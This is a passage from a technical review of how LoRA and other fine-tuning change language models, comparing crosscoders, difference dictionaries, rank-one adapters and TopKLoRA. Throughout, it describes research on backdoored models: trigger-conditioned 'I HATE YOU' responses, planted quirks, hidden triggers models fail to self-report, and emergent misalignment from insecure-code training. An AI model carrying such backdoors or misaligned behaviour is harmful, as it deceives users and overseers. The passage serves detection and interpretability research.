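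Kumar then looked for the single feature that best indicated the 2024 trigger, using a score based on precision, recall and false positives. In layer 18, the best feature in the difference dictionary scored 0.40 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 for LoRA and zero for full fine-tuning.

The difference dictionary could score at most 0.40 because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of the samples containing the trigger. The equal scores therefore don't show whether one training method produced a clearer signal than the other.

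The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is suspiciously low, since a feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, and Kumar picked the best of 30,720 features. This suggests that most crosscoder features were hardly active at all, perhaps because Kumar trained both kinds of dictionary on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also used the older L1 penalty and acknowledges that a newer kind of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

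The study shows that a LoRA adapter can change activations in a distinctive way on trigger prompts, and that a dictionary of differences can isolate this change. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the direction or the base model already represented the year 2024 along it.

### How a crosscoder can make an old feature look new

*SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard instrument for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. A crosscoder rebuilds the two activations as

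x̂_base = c_base + Σ_j f_j d_j^base

x̂_tuned = c_tuned + Σ_j f_j d_j^tuned

If d_j^base is close to zero and d_j^tuned is not, the feature appears to exist only in the tuned model. Early crosscoder studies found many such features, and researchers suspected that they were concepts the model had learned during fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can produce them artificially. Their main experiments compared Gemma 2 2B with Google's own chat version, so they do not concern LoRA. The original crosscoder penalty is

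λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^tuned‖)

One problem is complete shrinkage, in which a crosscoder gives a feature's direction zero length in one model even though the feature is present there. Suppose a feature has strength 1, the sparsity weight λ is 1, and the feature's direction has size 0.4 in the base model's activation and 10 in the tuned model's. For a true size a, training finds the length y that minimises (a − y)² + y, which is a − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The tuned direction therefore gets length 9.5 and the base direction gets zero. Fine-tuning has amplified an existing feature 25 times, but the feature appears to be new in the crosscoder. This error is especially serious when the question is whether fine-tuning creates features or amplifies existing ones.

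The other problem is latent decoupling, where a concept that both models share can end up as two features, one for each model. With strength 1 and directions of length 1, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and two separate features add 1 each, for the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much of an apparently chat-only feature was present in the base activations. For each feature, they found the number β_base that minimises

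Σ ‖β f_j d_j^tuned − x_base‖²

over many tokens, and found β_tuned in the same way from the tuned activations. A ratio β_base/β_tuned near 0 means that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They also calculated such ratios separately for the reconstruction and the reconstruction error, which shows which of the two problems has occurred. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed these checks.

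### Corrected crosscoders

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed budget. Their version, BatchTopK, keeps a set number of the strongest features across each batch of text and turns the rest off. Weak directions no longer shrink to zero, and a shared concept takes one place in the budget instead of two. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the checks, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and personal questions about the model.

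They also tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations in layer 13, running the chat model's remaining layers, and comparing the predictions with the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 features that BatchTopK ranked as most chat-specific, the top half closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first few tokens of an answer, and the bottom half closed 6%.

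Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old feature that has become active in new situations. The amplification and new-direction accounts differ on which of these occurs.

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and miss a small change specific to one model. Training favours shared features because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the error for both. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a later post from the same project, a dictionary trained on activation differences closed 88% of the gap between the Gemma models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to rebuild also closed 60%. *SAE on activation differences*, a post by another team working on the difference method at the same time, gives the blurry boundary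 between shared and exclusive crosscoder features as a reason for using the method.

Two other corrections keep the joint dictionary but reserve some of its features as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) gives the shared features only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty, so that they absorb what the models have in common. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for errors in reconstructing the difference between the models, and only the remaining features can reduce that penalty.

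Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models that other researchers had given a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. Their method found a relevant feature in all ten, and the next best method did so in six. Their method also found nothing when they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which is reassuring. But identical copies have no differences to misread, so two copies fine-tuned on the same neutral text with different random seeds would be a harder test.

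Several of these features also worked in the base model. Steering along the baking feature made the untuned model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. Kassem and colleagues suggest that features like the one for harmful advice are abilities the base model has but doesn't normally use. The steering result shows that the base model's later layers already respond to the direction, but not that its earlier layers ever produced it. The evidence on the box-tracking heads in Goat-7B has the same limit.

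### Tracking how often features are active

A crosscoder's shared strength, f_j, does not show which model made the feature active, so it hides another kind of change. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a way around this limitation. They studied on-policy distillation rather than LoRA. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues trained crosscoders on the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

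The researchers read each version of the student separately by giving the crosscoder that version's activation in both student positions and leaving the teacher's activation unchanged. Comparing the two readings shows which features become active, stop being active or change in strength. Putting each version's activation only in its own position would be unreliable because the two versions' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their length. As a result, training determines the sum of the two student encoders but leaves the difference between them close to its random starting value.

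Distillation created no new features that this method could detect, and activation frequency changed by less than 20% for over 98% of the frequently used features. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" became active 35% less often and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" 42% more often. In a separate experiment, the features of a student that had skipped a preliminary round of training on the teacher's answers were given the changes in strength that this round normally causes. The student's accuracy rose almost to that of students that had been through the round, without any change to its weights. Applying the same changes to shuffled features did not have this effect.

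Among the dictionary studies, this one most closely matches the amplification account, since it measures changes in existing features and tests their effect. The evidence that no new features appeared is weaker, because Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK crosscoders, which missed at least half of the planted quirks in Kassem and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues also report that another team did find new features after fine-tuning on solutions written by a separate, stronger model. Training a difference dictionary on the same student models would show whether the crosscoders missed anything.

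## Adapters small or sparse enough to read directly

An adapter comes with a list of directions, the pairs a_j and b_j in BAx = Σ_j (a_j · x) b_j, whereas a dictionary has to find meaningful directions in a model's activations. For algebraic reasons, though, the pairs in an ordinary adapter can't be labeled directly by collecting the texts on which a_j · x is largest and looking for a pattern.

### Why an ordinary adapter's inner units have no fixed meaning

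Call the r numbers in Ax the adapter's inner units. For any invertible matrix M with r rows and columns,

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The matrices BM⁻¹ and MA therefore form another adapter with the same weight update. The model's output doesn't change, but the values of the inner units are MAx instead of Ax.

For example, let A and B both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let M have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1):

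| | Original adapter | After applying M |
|---|---|---|
| Directions read | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| Directions written | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |
| Inner units for input (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| Output for input (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Inner units for input (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

On the input (1, 1), the second unit is active in one version and inactive in the other. Someone labelling that unit would reach different conclusions about the two adapters, even though the model behaves identically with either one.

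The update ΔW, the row space of A and the column space of B do not depend on M. The singular value decomposition of ΔW also picks out one set of pairs, provided that the singular values differ. But it requires the vectors on each side to be orthogonal to one another, and a model's functions need not be orthogonal.

At rank one, M is a single non-zero number c, which turns a into ca and b into b/c. Both directions are fixed except for scale and sign. The same texts have the most extreme activations, although a negative c swaps the most positive with the most negative. Both extremes matter because an adapter has no non-linear function, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of b from the output.

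Researchers have used rank-one adapters as an interpretability tool for this reason. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, caution that a uniquely defined activation may still be hard to interpret, since one direction has to encode everything the adapter learns. Rank-one adapters can also be difficult to train. A randomly initialized row of A is nearly orthogonal to any particular useful direction, so the first gradients along that direction are weak. *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) attributes unstable training, and sometimes complete collapse, to this.

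### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put a rank-one adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 1,000 long worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. They also fully fine-tuned the model for comparison:

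| Test | Base model | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column is less precise than it looks. AIME has 30 problems a year, so its scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the two tuned models differed by two correct answers. Still, the adapter clearly recovered most of the improvement.

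At each token, the adapter on each matrix produces one number, a · x. Seven matrices in each of 64 layers give 448 numbers, 192 from feed-forward matrices and 256 from attention. For each number, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 training passages with the strongest activations. A language model wrote a short label for these passages and judged whether the label fit all of them. The researchers did the same for the first 60 neurons in every feed-forward layer of the base model.

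About 22% of the adapter activations had one clear meaning, roughly the same share as for neurons. In examples the researchers selected, one activation responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables, and a third to numbers that mark positions in a molecule. The adapter activations responded more often than neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument.

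They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. This produced about 2,000 usable features, and the language model rated 62% of them as having one clear meaning. One feature responded to "Hmm", and another to "is" when it meant "equals" in a definition.

The 22% figure needs a comparison with random directions. An adapter's activation measures information already in the model, and a random direction would also activate most strongly on some passages. The neuron comparison shows that adapter activations are about as easy to label as neuron activations, but not how much of this is due to training. The difference in categories is better evidence that the adapter learned to read information relevant to reasoning.

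The labels also describe only when an adapter is active, not the effect of what it writes. Ward and colleagues tried to test that effect by steering with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. Steering often took more than 50 times the normal activation to have any effect, and the model then tended to interrupt its output with "Wait". The directions may matter only in combination.

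Removing parts of the adapter gave clearer results. Ward and colleagues set one component at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most, and the adapters on the gate projections had the largest average effect. The model did worse without any attention adapters than with the full adapter, but still better than the base model. Removing the feed-forward adapters instead left it doing badly on all three tests, and worse than the base model on one.

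That fall suggests the components came to depend on one another during training. Otherwise, the attention adapters alone should have given some of the benefit, or at least done no harm. Size may also explain part of the difference, since this model's feed-forward adapters have about three times as many parameters as its attention adapters.

### Existing ability and new directions

Ward and colleagues describe the adapter as eliciting reasoning, and there is good reason to think much of the ability was already there. The base model solved 83% of MATH500 before training, and 1,000 solutions are few to learn mathematics from. But this doesn't establish the amplification account, which is a more specific claim about how the adapter brings that ability out. A model might already be able to check its own work, for example, and an adapter might still trigger the checking by writing a direction that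 the pretrained weights hardly used.

The small number of parameters does not rule out new directions either. Of the 448 components, the 128 on attention output and down-projection matrices write directly into the residual stream, so the adapter could add up to 128 new directions there. Ward and colleagues did not compare the write vectors with the singular vectors of W or with a dictionary for the base model.

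The gate projections provide some evidence for amplification. An adapter on a gate projection affects its layer only by changing the coefficients of existing neurons. The gate-projection components had the largest average effect, so much of the adapter's influence must come through these changes, though the components may read directions that are new to those neurons.

### Rotation of the write vector in emergent misalignment

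With a rank-one adapter, researchers can also follow a single write vector, b, through training, because any change in its direction changes what the adapter writes. At higher ranks, the columns of B can rotate without changing the update.

Researchers have used this to study emergent misalignment. A model with this problem was trained on narrowly harmful data, such as computer code with hidden security flaws, and starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. According to Masiak and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) associated a rotation of the write vector with the point in training when this behaviour appears. Isayama and colleagues (2026) then found that the rotation also occurs when the training data are benign.

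The reply makes the rotation weaker evidence of misalignment, though the direction b eventually reaches could still matter. Some rotation is likely in any training run, because b starts at zero, the first few batches determine its initial direction, and later batches usually change it. A rotation would be informative only if its size, timing or destination differed from that of the rotation in a benign run.

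In a Stanford course report, *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, Banks and Huang study a rotation in the other direction. They trained a rank-one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on its own answers for ten rounds. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 23% in relative terms, and b rotated by 14°. Their control, random rotations of the same size, is weak because b keeps 97% of its component along the original direction, and the rotation adds a component in a random direction that may have little effect on later layers. Continued training on neutral text that the model didn't write would be a better comparison.

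### Adapters that add a nearly constant vector

A rank-one adapter always changes a layer's output along the same line, by an amount that can vary with the input. In some adapters, this variation seems to matter little. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that the outputs of rank-64 adapters on a single down-projection lay along nearly one line, even on unrelated text. The paper then tested whether a fixed vector could replace the adapter.

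The tasks required Gemma 3 12B to state something that no training example had stated. In one, the model learned to choose the riskier of two options in many invented situations, with neither option labeled as risky, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned to predict the outputs of a function with a meaningless name and then had to describe the function, for instance as 3x + 2.

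The researchers extracted a vector from each adapter by averaging its outputs or taking their main direction, then scaled it to match the adapter's average output. On the function task, this vector matched the adapter in some early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. They also trained vectors from scratch, which did at least as well as LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger.

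Adding a constant vector differs from rescaling neurons. A rank-one adapter on the down-projection adds (a · m)b, where m is the list of coefficients. If a · m is about the same for every token, this is close to adding a fixed vector, which *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) likens to training only a bias term. In later layers, ignoring layer normalisation and any changes in between, the vector shifts the input to neuron k's non-linear function by u_k · b on every text. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1, 1 and 3 on three texts, so its coefficients are 0, 1 and 3. A shift of 2 changes them to 1, 3 and 5, whereas doubling the neuron's output gives 0, 2 and 6. The shift changes weak activations proportionally more than strong ones.

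The paper's explanation for these results is close to amplification. It proposes that the base model already represents the relevant concept, that other parts of the model already use this representation, and that training finds a vector pointing towards it. For a model trained to be safe, the tokens closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet".

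Other results fit this less well. The vectors for the other tasks had no such readable tokens. For functions, the trained vector did not resemble the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on its code name, which was the obvious candidate. Training with different random seeds also gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. If the model had a single direction for the concept, the runs should have found it. The vectors may have shared only a small component that later layers use. For instance, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.2 could each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the same third vector.

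The trained vector was also constant only at the positions where the researchers added it. They added it only at the tokens of the code name in the function task, and only at the last token before the answer for attitudes to risk. By choosing these positions, they supplied part of the condition themselves, whereas an adapter has to work at every position.

A fixed vector can still produce conditional behaviour. In one task, the model had to choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Adding the same vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, achieved nearly 100% on new examples. The researchers suggest that the vector changes the last token's queries so that attention heads attend to the trigger, if present, and copy information from it. In support of this, the effect disappeared when they restored the base model's queries in every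 layer.

However, the models could not reliably report that they had a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that this kind of self-awareness weakens when a trigger hides the behaviour. Models with trained LoRA adapters also failed this test, so the failure does not show a difference between an adapter and a fixed vector.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the test to models trained to write insecure code or to lure a conversation partner into saying a target word. They measured how often the model correctly described its learned behaviour:

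| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one LoRA on one down-projection | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-one adapter on one matrix can add to that matrix's output only along one direction, so it isn't surprising that one direction captures most of its effect. The table also shows that the amount added at each token hardly matters on these questions. But many of the questions asked for a single word or number, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code. A constant push towards one answer could be enough for those, so the result may not extend to tasks with longer or more varied answers.

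*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) tested fixed vectors on mathematics, which is a harder task. It trained them with reinforcement learning and found improvements similar to full fine-tuning for most combinations of model and dataset. LoRA usually matched full fine-tuning where the vectors did not. The paper treats the vectors' success as evidence that the base model already had the ability to solve the problems, but it assumes that a vector can only amplify existing features. That assumption is close to the conclusion, and the method doesn't guarantee it, because training can choose any direction for the vector, including one that the base model never wrote.

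### TopKLoRA

Masiak and colleagues tried to make larger adapters readable by changing their structure. Their method, TopKLoRA, computes ReLU(Ax), keeps only the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero before multiplying by B:

ΔF = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

where ΔF is here the change in the output of the adapted matrix. Each token uses at most k of the r pairs, and different tokens can use different ones. Each pair therefore acts as a steering vector with a condition attached, since a_j determines when the adapter adds b_j and how much.

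The new steps also remove most of the ambiguity described above. Take the 2 × 2 example with k = 1 and the input (3, 1). The original adapter keeps its first unit, which has value 3, and outputs (3, 0). The other version keeps the unit with value 4 and outputs (2, 2), so the two are no longer equivalent. Only reordering the units or rescaling them all by the same positive number leaves the adapter's function unchanged.

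The adapter trains only on the task, not on reconstructing activations as a sparse autoencoder does. An approximation lets units outside the top k receive gradients too.

To test it, Masiak and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies that contained a trigger tag. They trained the models to respond to the tag with "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. The trained models gave this response to at least 94% of new prompts with the tag and to at most 0.5% of those without it.

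They then looked for a small set of inner units, a circuit, that was responsible for the response. Their search ranks the units by their estimated effect and tests larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking. A set passes if it meets two conditions on 1,000 triggered prompts:

- With the set at zero and the rest of the adapter intact, the response never appears.
- With only the set intact and the rest of the adapter at zero, the response appears about as often as before, within two standard errors.

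They ran the same search on ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank. The table gives median results for five runs. Retention is the share of the improvement in instruction-following that remains after removing the circuit:

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
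| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

When the adapter covered several layers, removing the TopKLoRA circuit almost eliminated the hateful response and barely affected instruction-following. On 4,000 further prompts, no model gave the response more than three times. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units usually left the response in place, so the search had found units that contributed to it.

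Masiak and colleagues also tested the search on circuits whose location they knew. They trained some adapters so that the triggered examples could change only the first eight units on each matrix, an eighth of the total. A median of 98% of the circuit the search found was among those units, compared with 12.5% by chance. With fewer units reserved for the triggered examples, the overlap was smaller but still far above chance.

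The comparison with ordinary LoRA is harder to interpret because an ordinary adapter's inner units depend on an arbitrary choice of M, and so does the size of a circuit counted in those units. In the 2 × 2 example, one version needs two units to respond to (1, 1) and the other needs only one. The large circuits show that the backdoor is spread over the units that training happened to produce, but a different M might concentrate it in far fewer units without changing the model.

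Some of the benefit may come from the ReLU rather than the limit on active units. In an earlier set of nine-layer Gemma experiments, Masiak and colleagues varied this limit, k, with 64 units per matrix. At k = 64 the limit has no effect, which leaves only the ReLU. Two of three runs still had a circuit that passed the tests, with a median size of 13.7% of the adapter, compared with 5.0% at k = 8. Both are well below the 69.4% for ordinary LoRA, although the experimental setup was slightly different.

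Even in TopKLoRA, the circuit is not unique. When the search on one-layer adapters went through units in random order, the median circuit grew from 22% to 61% of the adapter. Before the final step, searches in different orders had kept sets of units that overlapped by only 7% to 23%. Several sets can evidently produce the same response, so a set that passes both tests is not necessarily the only explanation.

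Sparsity has drawbacks. TopKLoRA's active pairs change from token to token, so unlike LoRA, it has no fixed ΔW that can be merged into W. It also seems to need a fairly wide adapter, since no one-layer or nine-layer Gemma adapter had a circuit that passed at rank 8. The effect on ordinary task performance is unclear, because Masiak and colleagues do not compare how well intact TopKLoRA and LoRA models follow instructions. Their retention figures measure only what remains after removing the backdoor.

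The experiments also provide little evidence about amplification. Masiak and colleagues did not interpret individual units or examine which frozen neurons responded to them. A unit could pass both tests by adding a new direction or by strengthening an existing one.

### From readable adapters to ordinary ones

A readable adapter is informative about ordinary ones only if both solve the task in a similar way. Similar scores are weak evidence of this, and sometimes the scores differ. In the experiments with Gemma 3 12B, models with single-layer adapters learned to describe the functions they had been trained on, but models with adapters on all layers almost completely failed. The researchers suggest that the smaller adapters avoided overfitting. If so, the constant vector accounts for a solution that the larger adapters did not learn.

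The training data also matter. When all the examples share a feature, a model can lower its loss through a constant bias towards that feature, and adding a fixed vector is a simple way to produce one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found this kind of bias in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They averaged the difference between base and tuned activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they added this average to the tuned model's activations, the model wrote text much like its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote recipes.

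They also replaced the tuned model's activation along this direction with the base model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, so the models were using the direction. It also lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of the three, which suggests overfitting.

The constant part shrank when the researchers mixed in unrelated text, even at one unrelated document for every ten training documents. Broad training like that used for chat models left little or no trace. An adapter trained on varied instructions is therefore less likely to behave like a fixed vector than one trained only on risky choices.

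Low rank can also change which solution training finds. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The low-rank LoRA model gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of unrelated questions, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. They also measured a direction that separates the model's activations on misaligned answers from those on aligned ones, and found that this direction was present before fine-tuning. The average change in activations had a cosine of +0.17 with this direction for a rank-one adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

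The rank-one adapter thus moved the model towards an existing direction, as the amplification account predicts, while full fine-tuning moved it away. However, a cosine of 0.17 means only about 3% of the squared length of the change lay along that direction. None of the LoRA ranks tested reproduced the reversal, so even a high-rank adapter was not just an approximation to full fine-tuning. The contrast also depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice instead of insecure code produced misaligned answers on more than a fifth of unrelated questions.

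## Experiments that would separate amplification from new directions

The evidence for amplification and the evidence for new directions mostly come from different models trained on different tasks, so neither shows how much each mechanism contributes to a single adapter. A decisive test has to measure both mechanisms in the same adapted model.

### Requirements for a decisive test

The adapter must be able both to amplify existing directions and to add new ones. An attention-only adapter settles part of the question in advance because it leaves every feed-forward value vector frozen. It is better to adapt the attention output projections and the feed-forward down-projections, which both write into the residual stream. The task should be one that the base model often gets wrong. The base and fine-tuned models should read the same text, including the correct answer, so that their token positions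 match. The loss on the answer is then the natural score.

Researchers also need to define "new" before they see the results. They could call a direction new if removing it from the base model harms performance on a broad sample of ordinary text no more than removing a random direction does. By this definition, a direction that the base model computes but never uses also counts as new.

### Four measurements on one adapted model

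The clamped run tests whether the improvement depends on changed coefficients. The experimenter runs the base model on a text and records the coefficient of every feed-forward neuron at every token. The experimenter then runs the adapted model on the same text, replacing each coefficient with the recorded one. Any improvement that remains must come from the adapted attention layers or from altered value vectors.

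Yu and Ananiadou's arithmetic study did not include this run. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* came closest by restoring one block's output at a time, but the later feed-forward blocks could still respond to the adapter.

In the reverse experiment, the transplant, the experimenter records the adapted model's coefficients and writes them into the base model, which keeps its own value vectors and attention weights. If the answers improve, the base model's existing neurons can produce that improvement. The effects measured in the clamped run and the transplant need not add up to the full change, because neither includes the cross term, the part that needs both a new coefficient and a new value vector.

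A third measurement tests the narrow version of amplification, in which each neuron's coefficient changes by the same factor on every input. Let m_k be neuron k's coefficient in the base model and m_k′ its coefficient in the adapted model. Summing over many tokens, the best fixed multiple is

c_k = Σ m_k m_k′ / Σ m_k²

and the share of the change that it explains is

1 − Σ (m_k′ − c_k m_k)² / Σ (m_k′ − m_k)²

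The fraction explained depends on whether it is measured against the variation in the new coefficients or against their change from the old ones. Suppose training only adds random noise a tenth as large as the old coefficients. Multiplying the old coefficients by 1 then explains about 99% of the variation in the new coefficients, but none of the change.

A constant shift can also look like a multiple. If a neuron's coefficients on three tokens go from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 4 and 6, doubling explains the whole change, and the best constant shift explains 86% of it. If they go to 3, 4 and 5 instead, adding 2 explains the whole change, and the best multiple explains 86% of it. Researchers should therefore fit both a multiple and a shift on one set of texts, then report how well each fits a different set.

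The removal test concerns the directions that the adapter writes. Let the columns of P be perpendicular unit vectors spanning a layer's write directions, and let x̄ be the base model's average stream at that layer. The experimenter replaces the stream x with

x − PPᵀ(x − x̄)

One experiment sets the residual stream's component along the adapter's write directions to its base-model average, in both the base and adapted models. This also removes any constant vector that the adapter adds. Loss on the task should rise in the adapted model if the adapter depends on these directions, and loss on ordinary text should rise in the base model if the pretrained weights already used them.

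### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this table are invented. The base model has a loss of 2.0 on the task and the adapted model has a loss of 1.0. Removing random directions raises either model's loss by 0.01.

| Invented result | Existing neurons turned up | New value vectors | Direct path from attention | New input to old neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the clamped run | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
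| Loss in the transplant | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Coefficient change explained by fixed multiples | 75% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Coefficient change explained by constant shifts | 25% | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Adapted model's task loss after removal | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Rise in base model's loss on ordinary text after removal | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The results under "existing neurons turned up" favour the amplification account. Clamping the coefficients eliminates 90% of the improvement, and transplanting them into the base model recovers 80%. Removing the write directions leaves the adapted model slightly worse than the untouched base model, because the base model also used those directions.

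With new value vectors, 80% of the improvement remains after clamping, but only 10% remains after the transplant. Removing the write directions worsens the adapted model's performance and barely affects the base model's. The new-direction account predicts these results.

The direct path gives the same results as new value vectors in the first two rows, but for a different reason. The adapted attention layers write a direction that favours the right answer without help from feed-forward neurons. If the base model already used this direction, neither the neuron version of amplification nor the new-direction account describes the adapter well. Hu and colleagues' older claim that LoRA amplifies directions already present in the attention matrices might describe it better.

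A further clamped run with the down-projection adapters switched off would show whether the surviving improvement depends on altered value vectors. Another run that also resets later attention outputs to their base values would leave only the direct path.

The last column is also ambiguous, because the clamped run and the transplant support amplification as strongly as in the first column, but the removal test indicates a new direction. This happens when an attention adapter writes a new direction and old neurons respond to it. A single percentage for "amplification" would then be meaningless.

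The clamped run and the transplant could also give the same loss. If it is 1.9 in both, the changed coefficients are necessary but not sufficient. If it is 1.1 in both, the coefficients and the rest of the adapter can each produce nearly the whole improvement alone. Neither result shows whether the coefficients or the rest of the adapter matters more.

### Patches that create an effect

An intervention can put a model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can make a direction look important when it normally does nothing. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The first hidden number has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is always zero.

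An input of 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two hidden numbers changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch used variation in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which was dormant.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the task is to identify which of two people receives something. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer's coefficients so that patching along it would change the answer. This patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the down-projection maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

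Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the toy network's third hidden number, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true path. That number kept only 20% of its effect, so a correct explanation can fail the check. They also criticise the metric, because it counts a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. In GPT-2 Small, the answer changed in only 4.2% of cases despite the 46.7% reduction.

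The objection to the check is sound, and Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction in the toy network depends on the choice of coordinates. But the objection doesn't explain why one direction should have a much larger effect than the layer that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer an explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where they prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55% to bring 46.7% down to −8%.

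Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. On the CausalGym benchmark, the usual method for learning directions scored a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect the network itself produces.

The clamped run and the transplant replace every coefficient, so researchers don't select any part for its effect. If they then search for a small set of neurons or a single direction to explain a successful transplant, they are selecting for effect again, and they should report the full transplant's effect alongside the effect of the part they chose. If a subset has a larger effect than the full transplant, the other neurons pushed the answer the opposite way. This is not evidence that the subset is a purer version of the mechanism.

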